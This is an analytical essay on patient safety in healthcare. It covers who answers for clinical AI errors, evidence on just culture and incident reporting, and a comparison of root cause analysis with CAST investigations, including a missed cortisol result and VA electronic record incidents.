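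Lawton and colleagues expect something similar in hospitals, where a doctor could become a *liability sink*, a person who absorbs legal responsibility for a system's errors while having little control over them. In their example, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it, may also make the doctor doubt a sound judgement. If the patient is harmed, the doctor is usually an easier target for a negligence claim than the software company.

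Tom Lawton, who co-wrote both this paper and the one on the AI Clinician, heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford. His declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".

Besides facing lawsuits, some clinicians develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after an error, and a few take their own lives. Learning from an incident can help them recover, but learning is difficult when no one can explain the AI's advice. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to respond by switching the software off, and patients would then lose any benefit it might have brought.

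They propose two alternatives to the usual model, in which the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it:

- **The AI makes predictions.** In the diabetes example, it could estimate the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment. The patient and the clinician would discuss the estimates and choose.
- **The AI joins the conversation.** It could ask the patient about any worries over starting insulin, and explain its view to the clinician as a colleague from another specialty might.

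The clinician would still make the final decision, but would have a larger part in reaching it. Lawton and colleagues think this would make it fairer to hold the clinician liable.

Under both alternatives, the clinician still depends on the software. If the estimated risk of a heart attack is wrong, the decision may be wrong for a reason that neither the doctor nor the patient could detect. Lawton and colleagues recognise this and suggest reforming the law on defective products to cover faulty AI information.

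The design that is fairest to clinicians may also not be the safest for patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care physicians to make difficult treatment decisions with imperfect AI advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw a less prescriptive kind of advice. This single experiment did not test either of the alternatives above, but it is a reason to compare designs before assuming that less direct advice is better.

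Lawton and colleagues' warning about liability sinks is mostly a prediction. They support it with legal reasoning and a comparison with self-driving cars, but cite no case in which a court held a clinician liable for an AI's error. Their argument still shows that giving a clinician the final say is not enough to make the arrangement fair.

### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can fully predict what such a machine will do, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible when it causes harm. Habli and colleagues take a similar view of clinical AI.

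Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or at least a new one. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that the idea depends on too narrow a view of what it means to hold someone responsible. Healthcare also had such gaps long before AI, as the 1997 vincristine death shows. Ryan and colleagues accept that gaps also occur without AI, but think AI makes them worse because its workings are opaque and the conditions in which it will operate safely are hard to define.

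A defender of Tigard's view can add that someone always decides to use the software. Developers and hospital managers cannot predict which patients will receive bad advice, but they know that some will. A manager who introduces the software anyway has taken a risk on patients' behalf, and it is fair to ask the manager to justify it.

Someone can also accept responsibility in advance. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on board, whether or not the captain caused it. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a senior person could voluntarily accept responsibility for what a military robot does. A hospital board could similarly promise, before it switches on a tool like the AI Clinician, to explain and repair any harm from the tool's advice, even if nobody was at fault.

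Institutions could plausibly answer for clinical decisions made with AI. The law already treats them as persons that can owe duties and pay compensation, and Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers think institutions can also be morally responsible. If the hospital answered for a decision, patients would know whom to approach, and a doctor who had followed its policy in good faith would not have to answer alone.

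However, the captain's responsibility seems fair largely because the captain is in command. A hospital cannot rewrite a supplier's software, but it can refuse to buy it, restrict its use or turn it off. A board that gave up those powers in a contract would be making an empty promise. A commitment can create a duty to explain, compensate and improve, but it cannot make people deserve blame for something they could not have prevented. Porter and colleagues think an institution's moral responsibility ultimately comes down to that of its members, so unless the board names a person to carry out that duty, the problem of many hands returns.

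Ryan and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosopher Lauritz Munch and two co-authors that a gap in responsibility can protect people from unfair blame, and that handing decisions to AI can relieve them of a burden. Ryan and colleagues object that unclear responsibilities expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes. Their objection is persuasive for hospitals, where the person nearest the patient is likely to be accused first if nobody has settled beforehand who is responsible.

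Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between deserving blame and owing an explanation. Sometimes nobody deserves blame for an AI's bad advice, as can happen with a rare drug reaction, but it is much harder to think of a case in which nobody owes the patient an explanation.

### Mapping responsibilities before harm occurs

Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to record who is responsible for what before a system goes into use. Porter and colleagues start from the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. They distinguish four senses of "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Each can apply to the fluid example.

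| Sense | Meaning | The patient who receives too much fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being one of the causes | The software's advice and the doctor's prescription both contributed |
| Role | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | The developers' job may include telling users what the software cannot see |
| Legal | Being liable to a penalty or a claim for compensation | The hospital may have to compensate the patient |
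| Moral | Being open to praise or blame, or having to justify one's conduct | The doctor can be asked why the advice seemed reasonable |

Something counts as a cause of the harm if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. Several actors can meet this test, so investigators need not argue about who was the main cause. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have moral or legal duties.

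Porter and colleagues also set criteria for assigning a role fairly. The task must be clear, suited to its context and achievable with the support available, and it must not conflict with the person's other duties. If a hospital told one doctor to recheck every AI recommendation on a full unit, the task would probably not be achievable.

Ryan and colleagues turn this framework into diagrams that engineers can include in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. They first draw the planned actors, the tasks, and resources such as databases. They then use prompt words such as "late", "insufficient" or "biased" to imagine how each task or resource could fail. For each failure, they work out what each actor would be responsible for afterwards and add tasks that might prevent the failure.

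Their healthcare example is software that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. It was trained on ordinary patient records, which contained about 20 times as many entries from less deprived patients as from highly deprived ones. About 15% of the data were missing for highly deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. The software may therefore be less accurate for highly deprived patients and miss some who need treatment.

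It is difficult to say who is responsible for this bias. Staff at many clinics entered the records over many years, and one missed blood test makes almost no difference to the whole database. They kept the records to care for their patients, and nobody had the job of collecting data to train an AI. The diagram shows this gap in responsibility, and Ryan and colleagues fill it by giving the developer the new task of compensating for the bias by estimating the missing values. If this does not fully work, the developer has to explain what they did and how much risk remains.

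The clinician still has to answer for a wrong diagnosis and could become a liability sink. But a clinician who knows about the bias has a reason to question a "low risk" result for a deprived patient and can justify overruling it. The exercise therefore improves the clinician's knowledge, which Habli and colleagues say AI weakens.

The method is still largely untested. Ryan and colleagues report positive comments from experts, but have not formally studied it with safety practitioners or tried it on a real safety case. They also cannot prove that gaps in the data caused any particular wrong prediction. The new task may not remove the bias, because values estimated from the patients in the database could be wrong for people who rarely see a doctor.

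The York researchers have also changed what they mean by moral responsibility. An earlier version of the work, *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), tied it to whether someone deserves praise or blame. The later version ties it only to whether someone can reasonably be expected to justify what they did, partly because the researchers found the language of blame too condemnatory for safety work. This makes it easier to find someone responsible and should encourage honest explanations. But it doesn't settle what should happen when the explanation is bad, for example if the developer knew about the bias and kept quiet to protect sales. A hospital would still need a fair way to judge such conduct.

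The framework also does not directly record *to whom* each actor is responsible, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital using it could add this. In the diabetes example, the developer would owe the hospital a warning about the bias, the hospital would owe its clinicians that warning and enough time to act on it, and the clinician would owe the patient an explanation of the decision. The hospital would also have a duty to its poorer patients as a group to check whether the software was missing complications more often in them than in other patients, because no individual patient could find this out.

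## Does less blame make care safer?

Leveson, Hollnagel, Dekker and the supporters of just culture disagree about a great deal, but all of them expect care to be safer if staff do not work in fear of blame. Wachter and Pronovost accept this for honest slips but doubt it for people who keep breaking safety rules. The claim has five steps:

1. Staff fear blame less.
2. They report more of the incidents and near misses they see.
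3. The hospital learns why these happened.
4. It changes equipment, staffing or procedures.
5. Fewer patients come to harm.

Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Staff who feel safe reporting may still not do it because the form takes too long, and a hospital can collect thousands of reports without changing anything.

### Whether staff have become less afraid

Fear of blame is common. It was the dominant theme in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review of research on incident reporting. Nurses worried about their reputation, their income and legal action. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups in which many NHS mental health staff thought incident reports were mainly meant to assign blame. Ambulance staff in three NHS trusts described similar fears, but said things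 had improved over time.

People who write incident reports often blame someone. Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports*, analysed 2,148 reports submitted from primary care in England and Wales between 2005 and 2013. In 45% of the reports, the writer described a person as being at fault. In only 2%, the writer acknowledged personal responsibility or recorded that someone else had blamed them.

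One writer condemned a hospital doctor for disconnecting a terminally ill patient's pain-relief pump, but did not say whether the department was busy or the doctor had been trained to use the pump. Even among reports that named an organisational cause, such as short staffing, 56% also blamed somebody else.

These figures cover only the incidents that people chose to report. They also complicate the idea that blame suppresses reporting. Fear probably deters staff from reporting their own mistakes, but a wish to blame can lead them to report other people's. Some people who filed reports were responding to a complaint or expecting one.

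A policy against blame may not change how staff feel. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) studied 270 American hospitals, 211 of which had adopted just culture. More than half of the hospitals reported a positive effect, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. But just over half of staff in a national survey felt that their hospital held mistakes against them, little better than in 2007 (Physician's Weekly, 2018). Managers' ratings were about 20% higher than those of staff.

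More recent figures look better, but they are not comparable with the older ones because AHRQ, which owns the survey, released a new version in 2019. In 2024, 64% of staff at 445 American hospitals gave positive answers about fair treatment after mistakes, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Hospitals choose whether to take part, and AHRQ's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2025) warns that this may bias the results.

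The choice of questionnaire can matter even more. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* (Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 212 nurses at a hospital in Qatar, and 75% of the answers were positive. An earlier survey of nurses in Qatar used a different questionnaire and found only 23% positive about how hospitals responded to errors.

### Whether less fear leads to more reports

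Most research on this step uses surveys. Kim and Yu (2021), in *Effects of Just Culture and Empowerment on Patient Safety Activities*, asked 189 nurses in four South Korean hospitals about their hospital's culture and their own safety practices, such as checking patients' identities. Nurses who thought the culture was fairer tended to report safer practice. The correlation was 0.37, so perceptions of fairness accounted for about 14% of the variation in the safety practices they reported.

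A cross-sectional survey, taken at a single point in time, cannot show what caused what. Fair managers may make nurses more careful, but careful nurses may also have fewer mistakes to answer for and so think better of their managers. Good staffing could improve both. Each nurse also answered both sets of questions, so someone inclined to give high marks would raise both scores. Kim and Yu accept that they cannot infer a cause.

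Some surveys measure only whether people intend to report. Dwidar, Fakhry and Abdel-Hamed (2025), in *Just culture and its influence on nurse interns’ willingness to report*, asked 163 nurse interns in Egypt about their willingness to report near misses. An intern may sincerely say she would report a near miss but hesitate when it involves the person assessing her.

In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to change the culture at a Cairo hospital by giving 70 head nurses eight training sessions. They surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after the training. The nurses' average score for staying silent, on a scale from 9 to 45, fell from 31.8 to 19.7, and the nurses said they reported errors more often.

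That is a very large change to result from a month of classes for their managers. The study had no comparison hospital, and it relied on questionnaires instead of counting reports, so staff may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. One table of the head nurses' results also accounts for only 50 of the 70.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. None followed staff over time to see whether a better response to incidents led to more reporting. Forty looked at distress and recovery among staff, who generally fared better in supportive organisations. This is a good reason to support staff after an incident, whether or not doing so increases reporting.

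### Whether reports lead to safer care

Kyriakeli and colleagues describe an evaluation by Turner and others of a restorative programme in mental health care. After the programme began, incident reviews produced an average of 3.9 recommendations each, up from 1.9. The share of recommendations with a plan to check that someone had carried them out rose from 65% to 96%. But independent auditors rated 61% of the new recommendations as weak. Weak recommendations typically involve reminders or retraining, which, like the warnings on vincristine, depend on people remembering them.

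Leveson points out that withholding blame does not by itself stop the same thing from happening again. The hospital in her example could have forgiven the nurse every time a patient missed the drug without changing the handover.

Evidence on harm to patients is weaker still. Edwards found no association between just culture and hospitals' published quality ratings, which is a reason to doubt that adopting the policy is enough to make care safer. But the finding is a poor test of whether care would be safer if staff became less afraid, because most of the hospitals had adopted the policy without staff noticing much difference.

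Other research is more favourable. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* cites studies that link stronger safety cultures to fewer adverse events, and restorative cultures to lower death rates. But a well-run hospital is likely to have both a good culture and safe care, so these links do not show that the culture makes care safer.

Kyriakeli and colleagues' review includes an intensive care programme in which adverse events fell from 50 to 33 after nurses received mindfulness training and other support. The programme also changed how staff reported adverse events, so the fall is hard to interpret. The reviewers conclude that the research does not establish a reduction in patient harm.

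### The Mersey Care programme

The best-known attempt to put Dekker's ideas into practice was at Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in the Liverpool area with about 8,000 staff. *Restorative Just Culture*, by Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, describes how the trust changed its approach over 18 months. Managers stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. They replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone affected, and removed judgemental language from policies. They also cut the time for reviews from five working days to 72 hours, and arranged for the trust's counsellors to meet teams after serious incidents.

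In the trust's two operational units, disciplinary and suspension cases fell from 66 before the change to 37 afterwards. Kaur and colleagues also report fewer dismissals but give no separate figure for them. Staff reported between 7% and 18% more adverse events each year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378.

The fall in suspensions shows that managers changed what they did, but not that staff were less afraid, because a freeze on suspensions reduces them regardless of how anyone feels. The rise in reports is more encouraging, but Kaur and colleagues had to assume that the true number of incidents stayed about the same. They did not measure harm to patients.

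The programme saved the trust an estimated £2.5 million. This is half of the trust's combined savings of £4 million a year in salaries and about £1 million in legal and termination costs. Attributing half of the savings to the programme is an assumption.

The salary figure is also fragile, because most of the saving came from a single year. After adjustment for inflation and the trust's acquisitions, salaries cost £157 million in each of the two years before the change, £143 million in the next year and £154 million in the year after that. The savings with a clearer link to the programme, from fewer paid suspensions, less sickness, and lower legal fees and termination costs, total only about £1.1 million.

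The evaluation had no control group, so other changes at the trust could explain some of the results. For example, the trust was taking part in a national scheme to retain staff, and turnover started falling in early 2015, before the programme began in 2016. The researchers spoke mainly to executives and managers, although the programme was supposed to reduce fear among front-line staff. Two authors worked for the trust, and another was Dekker. NHS England (2021) later reported that some parts of the trust had embraced the new culture more than others.

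Mersey Care shows that a large health organisation can punish far fewer people without an obvious collapse in standards, but we do not know whether its patients became safer.

### Telling patients and offering compensation

Some American hospitals have changed how they respond to harmed patients, as well as how they treat staff. In a *communication-and-resolution programme*, the hospital tells the patient what happened, investigates, and apologises if the care was poor. It also offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Hospital lawyers had long feared that such openness would encourage people to sue.

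The University of Michigan's experience suggested the opposite. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that after the programme began, new claims there fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.8. Average liability costs dropped by more than half. But claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period. The university also employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance, which made it easier to settle cases without disputes between insurers.

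In 2018 Kachalia and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that introduced such a programme with similar hospitals that did not. The trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, and most other measures did not clearly change. Liability did not get worse at any of them. This result is less impressive than the Michigan one but more reliable because the study had a comparison group, and it is enough to answer the lawyers' main objection.

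Bruce Lambert and colleagues found in 2016 that a programme of this kind at the University of Illinois nearly doubled incident reports and halved claims. The programme included training and new ways of responding to incidents, so reduced fear may not have been the main reason for the extra reports.

None of these three studies showed that fewer patients were injured. A fall in claims could mean safer care, but it could also mean that families received an explanation and saw no need to sue. That benefits the families, and it may be enough reason to run such a programme.

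### Doctors with repeated complaints and claims

The evidence that most favours individual accountability comes from complaints and malpractice payments. In 2013, Marie Bismark, David Studdert and colleagues reported that 3% of Australia's doctors accounted for 49% of almost 19,000 formal complaints made about doctors there over 11 years. In 2016, Studdert, Bismark and colleagues reported that about 1% of doctors in the United States accounted for 32% of the 66,426 malpractice payments they analysed from 2005 to 2014.

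Some of this concentration is to be expected. Only about 6% of American doctors had a paid claim during those ten years, so a small minority had to account for all of them, and chance alone would have given a few doctors more than one. But if the claims had fallen at random on roughly 900,000 doctors, those with two or more would have accounted for only about 7% of payments, so chance cannot explain most of the concentration.

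One explanation is that some doctors are more dangerous than others, or worse at dealing with patients. In the American study, a doctor with three paid claims was about three times as likely to have another as a doctor with one, even after adjustment for specialty. If the doctor is the cause, redesigning the ward will not remove the risk, and the hospital should step in early with supervision, retraining or limits on what the doctor may do.

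Repeat claims also varied by specialty, with neurosurgeons about four times as likely as psychiatrists to have one. Within a specialty, some doctors treat more patients or accept cases their colleagues refuse, but the national database of payments does not record either. If difficult work is the cause, punishing doctors with many claims would encourage others to avoid the sickest patients, and the hospital would do better to make the risky procedures safer.

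The workplace could be a third cause. A doctor in a badly run clinic may receive complaints that any replacement would also receive. Researchers could investigate this by following doctors who change hospitals. The doctor is probably part of the problem if the complaints continue in a similar job, and the clinic probably is if the doctor's successor starts to receive them.

Even if individual doctors were the whole explanation, acting against those with a record would have limited effect on American claims. The 66,426 payments involved 54,099 doctors, so if hospitals had prevented every payment after each doctor's first in that period, they would have avoided fewer than one in five. Complaints in Australia are more concentrated, so early action might achieve more there. Claims and complaints are also incomplete measures of harm, because most injured patients never sue or complain.

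A hospital can act on a doctor's record without deciding that the doctor deserves blame. A surgeon with early dementia, for example, may need to stop operating despite having done nothing wrong. Leaving the problem to someone else can make it worse. Studdert and colleagues reported in 2019 that American doctors with several malpractice claims were more likely than others to move into smaller practices, where fewer colleagues are likely to notice a problem.

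### Why the number of reports is a poor measure

The number of incident reports depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them staff report, yet many studies treat a rise in reports as a success. Cooper and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting systems detect only about 10% of adverse events in hospitals. The following invented figures start from that estimate.

| Situation | Adverse events | Share that staff report | Reports |
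|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Staff become more open, care stays the same | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Staff become more open, care becomes safer | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Staff become more afraid, care becomes more dangerous | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

The number of reports stays the same in both the best and the worst outcomes, so a manager who saw only the last column could not tell them apart.

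Targets make the problem worse, because rewarding low incident counts can lead staff to hide incidents, as in the industries Leveson describes. She suggests encouraging reporting rather than rewarding the groups with the best records or setting goals such as zero accidents. Rewarding high counts could also fail, if staff responded by reporting trivial events or one another.

### A trial that could settle the question

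A convincing test would measure each step separately. Researchers could recruit a few dozen hospitals and randomly choose when each one starts a restorative or just culture programme. The hospitals still waiting to start would serve as the comparison group.

Independent reviewers would search random samples of patient records for adverse events, without knowing whether the hospital had started the programme. They could then check what share of those events staff had reported, which measures openness much better than the number of reports does. An outside team would survey staff anonymously about fear and inspect wards to see whether the hospital had made the changes it promised.

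To detect a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of patients harmed, the trial would need about 3,200 records in each group, and more to allow for similarities between patients at the same hospital. Reviewing them would be expensive, but hospitals already spend money on these programmes without knowing whether they prevent harm.

If staff reported a larger share of events but just as many patients were harmed, hospitals would need to look at what they do with the reports. If staff were less afraid but reported no more than before, fear was probably not the main obstacle. Researchers could also test Wachter and Pronovost's proposal by randomly assigning half of the hospitals to add fixed penalties for repeatedly breaking a few clear rules, such as hand hygiene rules. If infections fell at those hospitals and staff remained just as willing to report mistakes, the case for penalties would be much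 stronger.

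## Do systems investigations find and fix more than root cause analysis?

An incident report protects people only if someone works out why the incident happened and changes something. Hospitals have mostly relied on *root cause analysis* (RCA), a family of methods for working back from an event to its causes. *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* describes it as the mandated approach in most health systems. Critics argue that RCA teams usually stop looking for causes too early. These critics recommend methods that examine the whole system. The evidence on whether those methods uncover more causes is better than the evidence on whether hospitals then deal with the causes.

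### How hospitals carry out a root cause analysis

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008. A member of the quality department led each team of six to eight people, which included doctors and nurses from the departments involved. The team met once or twice, interviewed the staff concerned, and agreed on a report by email and phone. It had to finish within 30 to 60 days and choose one of four verdicts. If care had fallen below the standard, the team had to attribute the failure either to systems or to an individual practitioner. Aveling and her colleagues think hospitals should stop requiring this choice.

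The team proposed no changes in about two-thirds of the cases. In the other 106, the most common proposals were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reminders about an existing policy (15.2%). These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two different totals for proposals.

After surgeons left a sponge inside one patient, the team analysing the case concluded that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Surgeons kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case. That is a poor record, but the study has no comparison hospital, so we cannot tell how many cases there would have been without the analyses.

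Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, describe a similar failure. A patient having routine cataract surgery received the wrong lens because two lenses were in the operating room and the double check did not work. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, which this time the surgeon had picked.

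They give several reasons why RCA disappoints. Its name suggests there is one cause to find. Local staff usually carry it out, whereas airlines and nuclear operators use professional accident investigators. A fixed deadline can make finishing the report the goal. A team may also settle on a cause that is convenient for everyone and leave out those it has no power to change. For example, a hospital cannot redesign a supplier's equipment, so its investigators have little reason to examine the design.

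Some of the techniques also narrow the search. In the "five whys", investigators ask why an event happened, then question each answer in the same way, asking "why" about five times in all. In the lens case, "Why were there two lenses in the room?" leads towards the assistant who brought the second one, while "Why did nobody notice?" leads towards the double check. The team follows one path and may never return to the other. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, notes that the World Health Organization, the NHS and many others promote the technique without evidence that it works.

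These criticisms apply to RCA as most hospitals practise it. A well-trained team with enough time could use it to examine equipment, staffing and management decisions, and Peerally and his colleagues still call it a promising approach.

### Stronger and weaker remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. Removing the hazard by design is best, guarding against it physically is next, and warning people about it is weakest. Hospitals often use a similar three-level scale. The examples below apply that scale to the case of the wrong lens.

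| Strength | How the remedy works | Possible response to the wrong-lens case |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | It removes the hazard or makes the error very difficult | A cabinet releases only the lens that matches the patient's barcode |
| Medium | It helps people notice an error but still relies on them | A scanner warns staff if the lens does not match |
| Weak | It asks people to remember or to take more care | A poster reminds staff to double-check |

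All four of the hospital's actions were weak, which is normal. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care*, a review of research on local investigations, classed fewer than 7% of recommendations as strong or focused on the system. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of their recommendations. If strong recommendations are no more likely to be carried out than the rest, 100 recommendations would lead to only three to five strong changes.

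The scale ranks types of action and does not measure results. The history of vincristine supports the scale's general principle, but a hospital still has to check whether a change has worked. A strong remedy doesn't help if it addresses the wrong hazard, and a new device can introduce hazards of its own.

### How a CAST investigation works

CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating harm and uses the same model as STPA. *Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) of an Adverse Event* (Harrington, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) applies it in six main steps to a missed test result at a respected American medical centre.

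1. The investigators name the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the constraints that should have prevented the hazard.
2. They write a timeline of events and list the questions it raises, without drawing conclusions yet.
3. They draw the control structure, starting with the people and equipment closest to the patient.
4. They take each controller in turn, up to managers and regulators. For each one they record its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, and what the people involved believed. They then look for the information and pressures that made those beliefs seem reasonable.
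5. They look for problems that affect several parts of the structure, such as poor coordination, a recent change or pressure to save money.
6. They recommend changes at every level.

The fourth step differs most from an ordinary RCA. If a clinician wrongly believed a result was normal, investigators ask what feedback could have corrected that belief and who could have provided it.

### The missed cortisol result

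The patient had breast cancer and was due for surgery after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. Immunotherapy can damage the body's ability to make cortisol, a hormone people need to cope with illness and surgery. At a presurgical visit, staff took blood at about 2 p.m. The patient was short of breath and had a heart rate of 122. The cortisol result was 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, below the normal afternoon range of 3 to 12.

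The provider who ordered the test, an *advanced practice provider* (a nurse practitioner or physician assistant who does some work that only doctors used to do), did not notice the low cortisol result. The provider suspected a blood clot in the lung and sent the patient to urgent care, where staff found no clot and missed the cortisol result. A heart scan the next day was normal. The surgeon and the oncologist were told about the symptoms and had access to the results, but neither made the diagnosis. Ten days after the test, a cardiologist outside the hospital saw the low cortisol. The patient received treatment elsewhere, recovered, and had the operation about two weeks later.

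The hospital's RCA concluded that the provider had read the results too quickly and lacked expertise in cortisol. It found that no doctor had played a substantial part, so the group that reviews doctors' care declined to investigate. The hospital reminded presurgical staff to read results carefully. It also changed its software to flag cortisol results outside the normal morning range of 5 to 25.

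The MIT researchers who then applied CAST found that no software had failed. The screen normally showed abnormal results in red and normal ones in black, but the laboratory had never entered a range for flagging cortisol, so even a dangerously low result appeared in black. The normal ranges were in a note that clinicians could open from an asterisk. According to Harrington and colleagues, most clinicians did not know what the asterisk meant, although a later presentation of the case says that most of those interviewed could explain it. Clinicians who knew about the note still had little reason to open it for a result that looked normal. The screens also did not show when staff had taken the blood, which clinicians need to know because cortisol falls during the day.

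The laboratory had left cortisol results unflagged for 15 years. For the first 13, most people ordering the test were hormone specialists, who could interpret the results without a flag. Then the hospital made it a standard presurgical test for patients who had received immunotherapy. Managers explained to the presurgical staff why the test mattered but gave them no detailed guidance on reading the results. Nobody checked whether the presurgical staff could interpret them without a flag.

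The staff were also short of time. Administrators had scheduled 30-minute appointments. Presurgical providers tried to see one patient an hour, but none of that hour was reserved for reading results, and this provider was also running the unit. Staff had complained about time pressure, but administrators found it hard to justify spending money on a problem that nobody had linked to a particular injury. None of the hospital's past RCAs had named the schedule as a factor. Those analyses ended with the clinician, so administrators didn't get the kind of evidence they were most likely to act on.

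Federal rules did not settle whether the laboratory had to flag the test. One inspector told the researchers that an unflagged cortisol test would break the rules, but another said that a note giving the range was enough.

In the 2026 presentation *Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event*, Thomas, Harrington and Leveson describe asking staff how many common tests had no working flag. Most did not know, and one answer was that 99.9% of tests had flags. The researchers then asked for a software script to check, and it found that flags were effectively disabled on 15% of common tests (the 2024 report applies this figure to common presurgical tests). Nobody at the hospital was responsible for finding or fixing the disabled flags.

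This is the most valuable finding in the case because each of those tests could mislead clinicians in the same way. The provider also easily passes Reason's substitution test, since five clinicians in all missed the result, including doctors with much more training.

### What each investigation proposed

The recommendations from both investigations fit roughly on the three-level scale.

| Recommendation | Who proposed it | Strength |
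|---|---|---|
| Remind presurgical staff to read results carefully | The hospital | Weak |
| Flag cortisol using the morning range | The hospital | Medium, but sometimes misleading |
| Create separate morning and afternoon tests, each with its own flags | Harrington and colleagues | Medium to strong |
| Show normal results in green and keep black for results the software has not checked | Harrington and colleagues | Medium |
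| Give presurgical staff more time for each patient | Harrington and colleagues | Medium |
| Ask hormone specialists to write a memo on reading cortisol results | Harrington and colleagues | Weak |

The hospital's software change would have caught this patient's result, because 0.5 is below both ranges. But for other patients tested in the afternoon, the software would flag a normal result of 4 as low and fail to flag a result of 15, which is too high. Clinicians who now expect flags might be less likely to question the high result. Other hospitals had already solved the problem by creating separate morning and afternoon tests.

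CAST produced dozens of recommendations, but some are weak and others are for further investigation. A hospital that struggles to complete five actions may not manage fifty, and it could issue the memo instead of funding the extra staff time because the memo is cheaper. Even the separate cortisol tests were delayed, because the hospital had frozen such changes until it installed a new record system the following year. The case compares two sets of recommendations, but it does not show how many the hospital carried out or whether clinicians now miss fewer abnormal results.

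### The cost, and a fairer comparison

Thomas and his co-authors estimate that the investigation took about 20 one-hour interviews and 10 hours of analysis. The estimate excludes finding a suitable case, writing the full report and having it reviewed. They expect hospital staff to need less time, because outsiders first had to learn how the hospital worked. A hospital could spend 30 hours on a serious incident, but not on every near miss.

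The comparison with RCA was uneven. The method's own developers carried out the CAST investigation, with FDA funding, and started with the RCA's findings. The hospital's team might also have found more with 20 interviews. The surgeon and the oncologist were unavailable, so the researchers could only suggest what the two "may have believed". The researchers also studied only one case, which they chose partly because they could publish it. Samost and colleagues' earlier study of surgical events has a similar weakness, because supporters of the approach helped write it.

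Researchers could test the methods more fairly by randomly assigning similar incidents to RCA teams and CAST teams with equal training, time and access to staff. Reviewers would judge the findings without knowing which method each team had used. A year later, inspectors would check which changes the hospital had made and whether the same problem had happened again. If the RCA teams did as well, that would suggest that the extra time and skill matter more than the method.

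### A hundred investigations of electronic records

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set up a specialist office in 2005 to investigate safety problems with electronic records. Its staff had training in healthcare, safety and computing, and worked with specialists in human factors. They got an account from the person who noticed the problem, examined the software's logs, consulted technical staff, and tried to reproduce the incident using invented patients in the live system. Investigations took about 30 days on average.

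*An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns* (Meeks, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 of the office's completed investigations, drawn from 344 reported incidents. It classified 74 as involving unsafe technology and 25 as involving unsafe use of technology. In 70 cases, at least two kinds of factor had combined, such as a confusing screen and a poor handover. In one, a pharmacist entered too large a dose of a diuretic. The software displayed a warning, but staff knew this warning was often wrong, so the pharmacist overrode it and a nurse gave the dose.

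The office also scored each problem for severity, frequency and how easily people could detect it. A high score required immediate action, such as a software patch, and a medium score required some solution, although training could count. The study does not report whether these solutions worked, but requiring a response at least makes it harder for a hospital to file a report without acting on it.

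Ordinary RCAs at the VA had very different findings. In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020) examined 88 RCAs that involved technology and a delayed diagnosis. They identified 172 safety concerns and classed 83% as problems with how people used the technology and 15% as problems with the technology itself. One concern was almost the same as the cortisol case. A laboratory test had no cut-off for abnormal results, so the clinician received no alert and missed the abnormal result.

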